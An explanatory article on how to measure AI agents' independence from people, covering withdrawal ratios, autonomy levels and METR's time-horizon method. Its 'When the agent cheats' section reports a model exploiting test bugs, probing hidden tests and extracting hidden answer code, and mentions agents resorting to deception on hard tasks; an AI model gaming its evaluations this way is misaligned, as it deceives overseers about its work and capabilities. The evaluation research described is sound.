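# Measuring How Independent AI Agents Are from Humans

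## What it means for an agent to be independent of people

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools to pursue a goal. The model reads the situation, picks an action such as running a program or sending a message, gets the result, and picks the next action. The software around the model, called the scaffold, carries text in and out, gives the model its tools and memory, and keeps the loop going. People use agents to write software, answer customers and operate laboratory instruments.

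Companies that want to save labour care how much an AI agent depends on people. Safety researchers care too, because people may find it harder to stop an agent that can carry on without them. Asking how much an agent still achieves when people stop supplying a particular thing is more useful than asking whether it is "autonomous", which both groups tend to treat as a yes-or-no question.

### What people supply

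Human input means anything a person supplies that the agent uses. It comes at four points:

- Before a task, people supply the goal, the context that makes sense of it, and the tools.
- During the task, they give approvals, corrections, answers to questions, and passwords.
- After the task, someone checks the work and decides whether to use it.
- Underneath all of this, people supply money, a legal identity that can hold accounts and sign contracts, hardware, electricity and repairs.

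An intervention is a human action during a task that changes or rescues the agent's work. Interventions get most of the attention because they leave a record. For instance, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that when the company's coding agent stopped itself, it did so to request missing credentials 12% of the time and to request approval 11% of the time.

An agent's reliance on people for its inputs is easier to miss. An agent that works all night without a message from anyone still uses a data centre that people built and an account that somebody pays for. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) score agents by reading their code instead of running them, and they concede that this method can overlook an agent's reliance on outside data or a working network. Transcripts have much the same limitation, since neither the code nor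 a transcript shows that somebody is paying for the agent's electricity.

### Ability, permission and need

Researchers have used the word "autonomy" for three different things: what an agent can do unaided (ability), what people permit it to do unaided (permission), and what it would lose if people withdrew (need).

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) treats independence as an ability. It sorts tasks by complexity, computes an agent's success rate at each level, and defines the agent's autonomy as the highest level at which it still meets a chosen success rate without human help.

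*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, which is closer to *permission*. In this sense, a very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has low autonomy, while an agent that can only call a calculator may have high autonomy if it runs all day in the background with nobody watching. A developer can make this decision in one line of the scaffold. In AutoGen, an open-source framework that Cihon and colleagues examined, each agent's setting for human input can be "always", "terminate" or "never".

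*Need* has the longest history of the three. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004) argued in *Founding Autonomy* that autonomy is a relation. An agent is autonomous from someone with respect to a given resource and a given goal, and otherwise it depends on them. On this view, "this agent is autonomous" is incomplete, like "this town is far".

An agent's permission to act and the number of actions humans take can change while the agent's ability stays the same. *HERA* (2026) describes an agent that measures quantum devices in two modes. In the first, the agent writes each measurement step as code and a human operator executes it. In the second, the agent executes the code itself. The operator switches between modes by typing an agreed phrase. Switching to the second mode gives the agent permission to execute the code without changing its ability, and the number of human actions would drop from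 one per step to almost none.

How much the agent needed people is harder to determine. On one device, it stopped during its first leakage check because the leakage was rising faster than the voltage, although the voltages were within the safety limits. It continued after the operator ruled the leakage acceptable. Its instructions told it to stop at any safety concern, so the pause shows what people had permitted, but not whether the agent needed the operator. Nobody can tell from the log whether it would have damaged the device or measured it perfectly well by continuing on its own, because nobody tested that. The agent also went idle whenever the company providing the AI model had an outage, and no typed phrase could change that. *HERA* subtracts this idle time from the agent's active time, which is sensible for timing an experiment, but a measure of need should include it.

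A gap between what agents are able to do and what they are permitted to do can also exist across a whole industry. Anthropic concludes from its usage data that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice.

### The withdrawal test

Need is a claim about what would happen if people stopped supplying something, so the direct way to measure it is to stop supplying it. Let *h* stand for some human input, and let P(*h*) be the agent's performance when it has that input, for instance the number of tasks it completes. P(0) is its performance on the same tasks without the input. The withdrawal test compares the two:

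R = P(0) / P(*h*)

When the input is removed, the agent loses a share equal to 1 − R, so it loses nothing if R is 1 and everything if R is 0.

Suppose a company receives 100 bug reports a week, and an agent fixes 80 of the bugs when it has everything people normally supply. An engineer answers the agent's questions and corrects its mistakes. Without the engineer, it fixes 60. Someone else pays for the cloud computers the agent runs on. If that person stops paying, the agent runs as before for six weeks, and then the cloud company closes the account.

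| Input withdrawn | Fixed in week 1 | R over 1 week | Fixed in 12 weeks | R over 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | n/a | 960 | n/a |
| The engineer | 60 | 0.75 | 720 | 0.75 |
| Payment of the cloud bill | 80 | 1.00 | 480 | 0.50 |

Over one week the agent seems to need the engineer and not the person who pays. Over twelve weeks the order reverses. Over a year the ratio for the unpaid bill falls to about 0.12, since the agent fixes 480 bugs out of a possible 4,160. None of these numbers is *the* independence of the agent. Each one answers a question that names an input and a period. (The engineer's 0.75 over twelve weeks is probably generous, because it assumes that the mistakes nobody corrected in week one don't make the bugs of week ten any harder.)

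Real projects show the same dependence on time, sometimes in the agent's favour. *MatHarness* (2026), which reports on an agent that does research in computational materials science, divides human interventions into one-time capability building and the oversight that every run requires. In capability building, a person fixes a problem, such as a calculation that keeps failing to resume from its saved state, and records the fix as a skill the agent can reuse. Averaged over *n* runs, this one-time part shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. If people withdraw after the twentieth run rather than before the first, the agent therefore loses mostly the oversight instead of both kinds of help. *MatHarness* treats the per-run part as the true measure of autonomy. That seems right as long as the work stays similar, but a new kind of problem would presumably require new fixes.

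Some inputs can also substitute for each other. If two people know a password the agent needs, withdrawing one person's help has no effect on the agent, but withdrawing both people's help may stop it from working at all. Testing inputs one at a time will therefore miss some dependence.

A high ratio can hide poor performance. An agent that fixes only 2 bugs with help and 2 without still scores a perfect 1, so reports of R should include P(0) and P(*h*). R can also exceed 1 if the user's involvement makes the results worse. Feng and colleagues point out that a user who cannot follow complex material may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided alone.

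The comparison can also cover more than two points. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) plots a curve for one input, human approval. Its agents work under a security policy, and a person has to approve any action that the system can't show to be within the policy. The measure, TCR@*k*, is the share of tasks an agent completes when it may call on a person at most *k* times. At *k* = 0 the agent works alone, and with unlimited *k* the measure reduces to problem-solving ability. The points in between distinguish an agent that recovers nearly all of its performance with one approval from one that needs thirty. The study computes the curve from records of finished runs by counting the approvals each would have required and assuming the person would have granted them. This takes little effort, but an agent that was actually refused might have found another way to finish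 the task, in which case the curve understates what it can do alone.

### Levels of autonomy

Most published schemes use levels instead. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's in-house agents by risk, traces the practice back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work, through the levels of driving automation that the car industry uses. For its own purposes it adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues, which take their names from the role left to the user:

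1. Operator: the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. Collaborator: user and agent plan together and divide the work, and the user can take over at any time.
3. Consultant: the agent leads, and asks for the user's expertise and preferences.
4. Approver: the agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, lacks a password or wants a sign-off.
5. Observer: the user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, and that is all.

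Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with one request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI, and keep the model and tools the same. At level 2, the agent tells the user when it hits a paywall, and the user decides whether the article is worth having. At level 4, it asks for login details and skips the article if it doesn't get them. At level 5, it works around the paywall by itself. The levels are a good vocabulary for designers because using them requires a product team to specify the user's role.

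This measurement has a limit that the psychologist S. S. Stevens described in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), which distinguishes four kinds of scale. A nominal scale only names things, like the numbers on football shirts. An ordinal scale ranks them, like the hardness of minerals. An interval scale has equal steps but an arbitrary zero, like degrees Celsius. A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero, like length, and is the only kind on which "twice as much" is meaningful.

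Levels of autonomy are ordinal at best. Level 4 leaves the user less to do than level 3, but the step from 3 to 4 need not be the same size as the step from 4 to 5, so averages can mislead. If one firm runs an agent at level 1 and another at level 5, while a second firm runs two agents at level 3, both firms average 3. Renumbering the top level as 10 keeps the order intact, and so loses no information, but it raises the first firm's average to 5.5 while the second's stays at 3. Stevens granted that psychologists often got fruitful results from averaging ordinal data, but he advised caution with the conclusions.

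One of Feng and colleagues' own examples shows that the steps between levels are unequal. Some AI companies' safety frameworks treat an agent's ability to earn its own revenue as a risk threshold. A level-5 agent might manage this alone while a level-4 agent fails. But Feng and colleagues note that the two pose similar risks if the level-4 agent only needs a user to click "approve".

Feng and colleagues also propose assigning levels through an assisted evaluation, which is close to a withdrawal test in reverse. The tester sets a pass mark T and starts the agent with no human help. If the agent fails, the tester adds approvals, then consultation, and so on until it passes. The kind of help it has when it passes determines its level. Suppose the pass mark is 80%, and one agent scores 79% alone while another scores 5%. If approvals raise both scores to exactly 80%, both agents are level 4, although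 their withdrawal ratios are 0.99 and 0.06. The tester has measured this difference, but the assigned level doesn't record it.

Feng and colleagues' levels have a further problem as a measure of independence from people, because the user can be another AI system. A level-3 agent that consults a second agent all day may involve no human.

Levels from different schemes can't be compared directly. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and metrics, sets out one scheme alongside that of Feng and colleagues. In the first, the AI is a "consultant" at level 2, where it acts only when a human invokes it. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, the *user* is the consultant, at level 3, and the agent leads.

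### What a continuous measure needs

A continuous measure of independence needs a unit, a zero, stated test conditions and an error bar.

A unit for measuring independence has to mean the same thing each time it is counted. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a work on AI systems for chemistry, proposes reporting a human-intervention rate alongside the autonomy level. This rate is the number of points at which a person must step in, divided by the number of consequential decisions in the workflow. It can distinguish two systems at the same level, but it counts every intervention equally. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval after each mouse click is more or less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several search tools, and they find no general answer. Minutes of human time, or dollars, would be a more consistent unit than approvals.

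Zero on the scale should mean that people supply none of the named input. Without such a zero, ratios between scores are meaningless. For example, Anthropic had its model Claude rate the autonomy of individual agent actions from 1 to 10. Routine system monitoring averaged 8.0 and retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2, but these scores don't show that monitoring is two and a half times as autonomous. Anthropic presents them only as a way to compare actions with each other.

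Test conditions include the model, the scaffold, the tasks, the input withdrawn, the period, and what counts as help. *HERA* defines help strictly. It counts any message the operator sends after granting autonomy as an intervention, however minor, except a message resent unchanged after an outage. Not all evaluations are this careful. *New Report*, in which the US standards institute NIST announces a guide to statistics for AI benchmarks, lists unstated assumptions and poorly quantified uncertainty among the faults of common practice.

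JCGM's international vocabulary of metrology describes a *measurement result* as generally a value together with its uncertainty. In the bug-fixing example, the agent fixed 60 of 100 bugs without the engineer and 80 of 100 with the engineer, a ratio of 0.75. If the two conditions used separate sets of bugs, the 95% range for that ratio is about 0.62 to 0.90, so the agent might lose anywhere from about 10% to 38% of its output without the engineer. With 1,000 bugs in each condition and the same success rates, the range narrows to between 0.71 and 0.80. Neither range accounts for the chance that another company's software breaks in different ways, and testing more bugs from the same company won't help with that.

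## How long a task an agent can finish without help

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, introduced the best-known continuous measure of unaided work in March 2025. METR gives an agent tasks of very different lengths, measured by the time a human expert would need, and offers no help once the agent has started. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent spends on them.

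In the withdrawal test's terms, the time horizon measures P(0), where the missing input is human help during the task. METR doesn't run the same agent with a helper, so there is no P(*h*) to compare it with and the ratio R can't be calculated. The measure does have a unit that anyone can understand. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, call this anchoring of AI ability to an outside scale the key idea of the method.

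### From tasks to a curve

Time Horizon 1.1, the suite that METR used for most of 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives some examples. The shortest tasks include questions about the syntax of a programming language, which take a person a few seconds. Speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies takes a programmer about eight hours. One of the longest tasks, fixing the control algorithm of a four-wheeled robot whose wheels slip, takes about 30 hours.

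Each task comes with written instructions and a program that marks the result as a pass or a fail. It must also be one coherent piece of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. METR has in mind long tasks like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem.

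METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks and times them. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent. Each task typically gets about four attempts. METR keeps the successful ones and takes the geometric mean of their times, multiplying the *n* times together and taking the *n*th root. Successes of 1, 2 and 4 hours give 2 hours, while the ordinary average would be 2 hours 20 minutes. The geometric mean suits these data because people's speeds tend to differ by factors (one is twice as slow as another), and it limits the effect of a single very slow attempt. For 29% of the tasks, according to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had no usable human times and used an expert's value instead.

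Next, the agent attempts each task six times, starting afresh each time, within a limit on time and on the amount of text it can process. METR fits a logistic curve to the passes and fails. This is an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% for very short tasks to near 0% for very long ones. If *t* is the human time for a task, the agent's predicted chance of success is:

p(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / T₅₀)^β)

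T₅₀ is the 50% horizon, since p is one half when *t* equals T₅₀. The slope β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The same formula looks simpler as odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

p / (1 − p) = (T₅₀ / *t*)^β

With β = 1, a task twice as long as the horizon has odds of 1 to 2, so the agent succeeds a third of the time. Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate *q*:

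T_q = T₅₀ × (1/*q* − 1)^(1/β)

For the 80% horizon the bracket is 1/4, so T₈₀ = T₅₀ × (1/4)^(1/β).

According to its research note on modelling choices (METR, 2026), METR groups closely similar tasks into about 80 families and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. To calculate the error bar, METR repeatedly resamples the families, tasks and runs, refits the curve each time, and records how much the horizon changes.

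### A fit by hand

Suppose an agent tries each of four tasks ten times. The second column gives each task's length in doublings above or below two hours.

| Human time | Doublings from 2 hours | Successes | Log₂ of the odds | Fitted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | −3 | 9 of 10 | 3.17 | 90% |
| 1 hour | −1 | 7 of 10 | 1.22 | 68% |
| 4 hours | +1 | 3 of 10 | −1.22 | 32% |
| 16 hours | +3 | 1 of 10 | −3.17 | 10% |

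Taking logarithms turns the odds formula into a straight line with slope −β. The results are symmetrical around two hours, so the line crosses zero there and T₅₀ is 2 hours. To get the slope by least squares, we multiply each number in the second column by the log odds in the same row, add up the products, and divide by the sum of the squared doublings. That gives −21.5 / 20, so β is about 1.07. The 80% horizon is then 2 hours × (1/4)^(1/1.07), or about 33 minutes.

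METR uses maximum likelihood instead of least squares, choosing the T₅₀ and β that make the observed passes and fails most probable. The two methods give similar results on these numbers (with maximum likelihood, β is 1.09 and the 80% horizon is 34 minutes).

This invented agent loses almost three quarters of its horizon when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%. Real agents can lose far more. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of only a little over one hour. With those two numbers, the formula gives a 99% horizon of around 20 seconds, which isn't credible. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks and would be much more sensitive to a few broken ones. But people who want to leave an agent alone with important work will care about reliability well above 50%,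 where the method is of little use.

### The trend

METR's first measurements covered models from 2019 to early 2025. The horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, so it grew a little more than threefold each year.

METR then expanded its test from 170 tasks to 228 in Time Horizon 1.1, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and updating 53. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These changes shortened the doubling time, measured from 2023 on, from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the measured speed of AI progress depends partly on which tasks METR included.

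| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The first five rows predate METR's March 2026 correction, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The last row comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about half that within weeks, although Cotra doesn't take the exact figure literally.

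METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow is more reliable than its estimates of individual horizons. METR treats each task's human time as exactly known, even when it rests on two or three attempts or a guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, included that uncertainty throughout the calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Accounting for failed human attempts, however, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, presumably because people who gave up would have needed longer than those who finished. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, but testing this would take data that ErnestScribbler had to request from METR.

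Nguyen and Fithian found a different problem with METR's curve, which assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. They estimated the relationship from data on 26 AIs and found that it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person half an hour is hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Measuring AI ability in human time, which is a ratio scale in Stevens's sense, doesn't make AI ability a ratio scale too. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth itself.

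### Running out of hard tasks

METR can only locate the point where an agent succeeds half the time if its suite includes tasks that the agent usually fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so the interval around its estimate extends to 66 hours, though no task is longer than about 30 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate, then about 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20 hours.

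METR tested how far other reasonable choices would move the 12-hour figure:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | Falls to about 7 hours |
| Treat every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | Falls to about 9 hours |
| Cap human times at 8 hours | Falls by 10–15% |
| Use a different curve | Falls by up to 35% |
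| Correct for noise in the human times | Falls by roughly 25–40%, very uncertain |

The difference in the first row comes mainly from a handful of public tasks about optimising machine-learning code, a kind of work Opus 4.6 is especially good at. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks.

In the second row, the agent does better, yet its horizon gets shorter. Suppose, for example, that an agent passes 75% of four-hour tasks and 95% of one-minute tasks. A logistic curve through those two points falls to 50% at about 104 hours. If the agent improves only on the one-minute tasks, passing 99% of them, the curve gets steeper and falls to 50% at about 22 hours. Occasional mistakes on trivial tasks can therefore lengthen an agent's horizon, because there is so little data on long tasks to constrain the curve.

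Nearly all these changes lower the estimate, so 12 hours is probably too high. But every revised estimate stays within the published interval, and METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

Longer tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays its programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee also suspects that many programmers would have to quit their jobs to take part. Even in Time Horizon 1.1, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

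### When the agent cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different horizons from the same runs. The model had cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold.

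| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The invented agent from the hand fit shows how a few runs can do this. Suppose that three of its seven failures on the four-hour task, and five of its nine on the sixteen-hour task, were cheating runs that the scoring program had passed. Counting them as failures leaves the horizon at 2 hours. Discarding them leaves 3 successes in 7 runs on the four-hour task and 1 in 5 on the sixteen-hour task, and the same straight-line fit gives about 3 hours. Counting them as successes gives 6 in 10 on both tasks and a horizon of about 20 hours. Only eight of the forty runs are affected, but they are all on the long tasks, where the curve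 is easiest to move.

Each of the three treatments is flawed. Counting cheating as failure ignores the chance that the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the runs assumes that cheating is unrelated to difficulty, but METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents routinely turning to deception or overreach on hard tasks. In this case, discarding them also left no data for several informative long tasks. The standard method seems the most defensible for estimating what work the agent will deliver, but METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. It relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't far ahead of other models.

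METR also needed people to catch the cheating. It uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers then examine them. Someone who gave the same agent a long job and relied only on automatic tests could receive work that passes every test but doesn't do what they wanted. So what counts as unaided performance depends partly on human review after the task.

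### The November 2026 update

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. The new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old one, and more open-ended tasks (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The length of the tasks models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year. The article credits these figures to the news site The Information.

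The longer tasks include some that an agent with a 40-hour horizon can fail, but they also make the human times less certain, because the times in the new suite are mostly estimates. In its March note, METR found that about 80% of its estimates fell within a factor of four of a task's true length. If that still holds, a task that METR lists at 40 hours could easily take from 10 to 160 hours. Errors on individual tasks partly cancel out across a large suite, but a shared tendency to guess too high or too low would not.

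METR considers other evidence besides the time horizon when it judges the newest models. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR based this judgment mainly on one task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on information from Anthropic. It also thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

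### Why a 12-hour horizon isn't 12 hours alone

METR's time horizon is not the length of time that an agent can act autonomously, according to the first answer in the FAQ on METR's site. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer steps and can often write code in one go. An agent might take two or three hours to finish a task that takes a person 12. Conversely, an agent could act alone for a month by watching a server and restarting it after each crash, though each restart might be only a one-minute task.

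An agent's reliability can vary widely among tasks close to its horizon, so the horizon doesn't separate the tasks it can do from those it can't. METR looked at GPT-5 when its estimated horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who could tell in advance which third a task belonged to would have a much better basis than the horizon for deciding whether to leave the agent alone with it.

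The human input that METR doesn't withdraw matters most for independence. People choose a goal, write instructions that a stranger can follow, build the environment and write the program that scores the answer. METR's staff also pick a suitable scaffold for each model and adjust it on a separate set of tasks to remove spurious failures. When the testing infrastructure breaks, they restart the runs. This is all reasonable in a test of ability, but it means that METR removes only the help people would give *during* the task.

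Handing a job to an agent can still leave a person with much of the work. Suppose a job takes an expert 12 hours, and an agent with a 12-hour horizon succeeds half the time. The expert spends 2 hours writing the job up for the agent and 1 hour checking the result, then does the whole job if the agent fails. On average, the expert spends 2 + 1 + (0.5 × 12) = 9 hours, so the agent saves a quarter of the expert's time. Even if the agent always succeeded, the expert would still spend 3 hours writing up the job and checking the result.

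The 12 hours also reflect the pace of people who know nothing about the project beforehand, which METR compares to that of a new hire or a freelance contractor. Someone who already knows the code might do the same job much faster, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily replace eight hours of an experienced employee's work.

### Messy work and judgment

METR's tasks are more self-contained and easier to score than most work. Lee points out that workplace tasks often connect to other tasks and involve other people, and that colleagues may disagree about whether someone did the work well. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers, engineers and businesspeople share the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR rejects that reading and has published some of the evidence against it.

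When METR introduced the time horizon, it found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, agents performed substantially worse when METR judged their results as a whole instead of scoring them automatically. METR has also estimated horizons in other fields and found similar exponential growth from very different starting points. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so "the time horizon of AI" means little unless the kind of task is specified.

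METR's *Progress Report* found the same unevenness in the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. When progress was easy to verify, agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks. In one such benchmark, they recreate a complex program in a different programming language without access to its source code. The agents were much weaker at strategic judgment, at stealth and at working out what an adversary would do.

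In its November update, METR tested judgment directly by asking models to design new AI evaluations. Its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rates newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". It isn't clear how that rating fits with the lack of useful designs, though perhaps a design can be competent and still not be worth running.

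Judgment tasks are hard to place on the time-horizon scale. The method needs a measure of how long each task takes a human and a clear pass or fail, but experts can spend a week on an evaluation design and disagree about whether it is any good. METR has only a few such tasks, and Matt Putz, one of its researchers, expects trends on them to remain hard to establish. The smooth exponential curve therefore covers the work that is easiest to grade. AI companies can also train their models most easily on this work, because they can check the answers automatically.

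*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard for its employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that forecasts based on METR's chart badly overstate what agents can do, because the 80% horizons they imply are 33 times the figure OpenAI published for its internal work and 41 times the figure Google published for its own. However, those horizons are extrapolated from a different index of AI capability, not measured by METR. Naam also credits METR with knowing about the gap and trying to close it.

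METR defends the exponential trend itself more firmly. Critics have asked why METR doesn't fit a straight line or a curve that levels off. For models up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential matched the data much better than a straight line, and also better than a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a fixed date. METR doesn't fit a curve that levels off because it has seen no sign of growth slowing, and without one, tiny differences in the data would drastically change the estimated ceiling.

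## How errors and recovery from them limit unassisted work

A time horizon doesn't explain why an agent fails more often on longer tasks. Toby Ord (2025) suggests in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that an agent can fail at any moment, so a longer task gives it more chances to fail. An agent that can do an 8-hour task may therefore fail at a 16-hour one, even if the longer task is like two 8-hour tasks in a row.

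### A constant chance of failing

Ord's model has a single number, the hazard rate *h*. This is the chance, per minute of human task time, that a run which has not yet failed fails now. If *h* stays the same throughout, the chance of finishing a task of length *t* is:

S(*t*) = e^(−*ht*)

Radioactive decay follows the same law, so the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life, T₅₀ = ln 2 / *h*. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. Ord suggests that success rates fall this way because a long task is a chain of subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task.

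To find the horizon at another success rate *q*, set S(*t*) equal to *q* and solve for *t*, which gives ln(1/*q*) / *h*. Dividing by T₅₀ removes *h*:

T_q / T₅₀ = ln(1/*q*) / ln 2

The horizon for 80% reliability is 0.223 / 0.693, or 0.32, of the half-life. (As a check, three stretches of that length succeed with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51, and together they last about one half-life.) For 99% reliability, the horizon is 0.01005 / 0.693, or about one seventieth, of the half-life. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten.

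METR first estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 137 minutes, which METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) later raised to 214. If the hazard were constant, the original figure would imply an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. METR's estimate was 25 minutes, according to tdko in the LessWrong thread *tdko's shortform*. The gap isn't decisive, because a reply in the thread puts the 95% interval at 8 to 65 minutes, which includes 44. The 25-minute estimate may also be slightly too low, because METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a fitting error that had generally lowered 80% horizons.

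But other models' 80% horizons are also shorter than predicted. Based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's original 50% horizon of 59 minutes, its 80% horizon should be 19 minutes, but METR estimated 15. Based on Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon of 12 hours, its 80% horizon should be nearly 4 hours, but METR estimated a little over one.

The model fits people even worse. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours. With a half-life of 1.5 hours, they would have finished about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but they finished over 20%. (Ord's paper gives the prediction as 6.25% because it mistakenly halves the success rate each time the task length doubles instead of every 1.5 hours.) Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the data may mix people of different ability.

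### A falling hazard, or a mixture of tasks

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard way to let a hazard change over time:

S(*t*) = e^(−(*t*/*s*)^κ)

The scale *s* stretches the curve and κ sets its shape. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, rises during the task if κ is above 1, and falls if κ is below 1. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. GPT-5's two original horizons, 137 and 25 minutes, imply a κ of about 0.67.

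This persuaded Ord to give up the constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). The change matters most far from the 50% horizon. With κ at 0.6, an agent finishes 20% of tasks four times as long as its 50% horizon, compared with 6% under a constant hazard. But its 99% horizon is less than a thousandth of its 50% horizon, compared with a seventieth under a constant hazard. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve and METR's logistic curve fit about equally well, each doing better on seven models. Yet Ord notes that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic's, so nobody really knows how long a task these agents can do with 99% reliability.

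The measured hazard can fall across a set of tasks even when it doesn't fall within any single task, so a falling hazard doesn't necessarily mean that an agent that survives the early part of a task has understood it and will probably finish. Suppose half the tasks of every length are hard and half are easy, and an agent has a constant hazard on both kinds, with a half-life of 30 minutes on the hard ones and 8 hours on the easy ones.

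| Task length | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Average | Prediction from one 91-minute half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 63% | 97% | 80% | 86% |
| 91 minutes | 12% | 88% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 0% | 50% | 25% | 3% |

The average has a 50% horizon of 91 minutes and an 80% horizon of 20 minutes, rather than the 29 minutes that a constant hazard predicts. It also declines slowly at long task lengths, because almost all the remaining successes are on easy tasks. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

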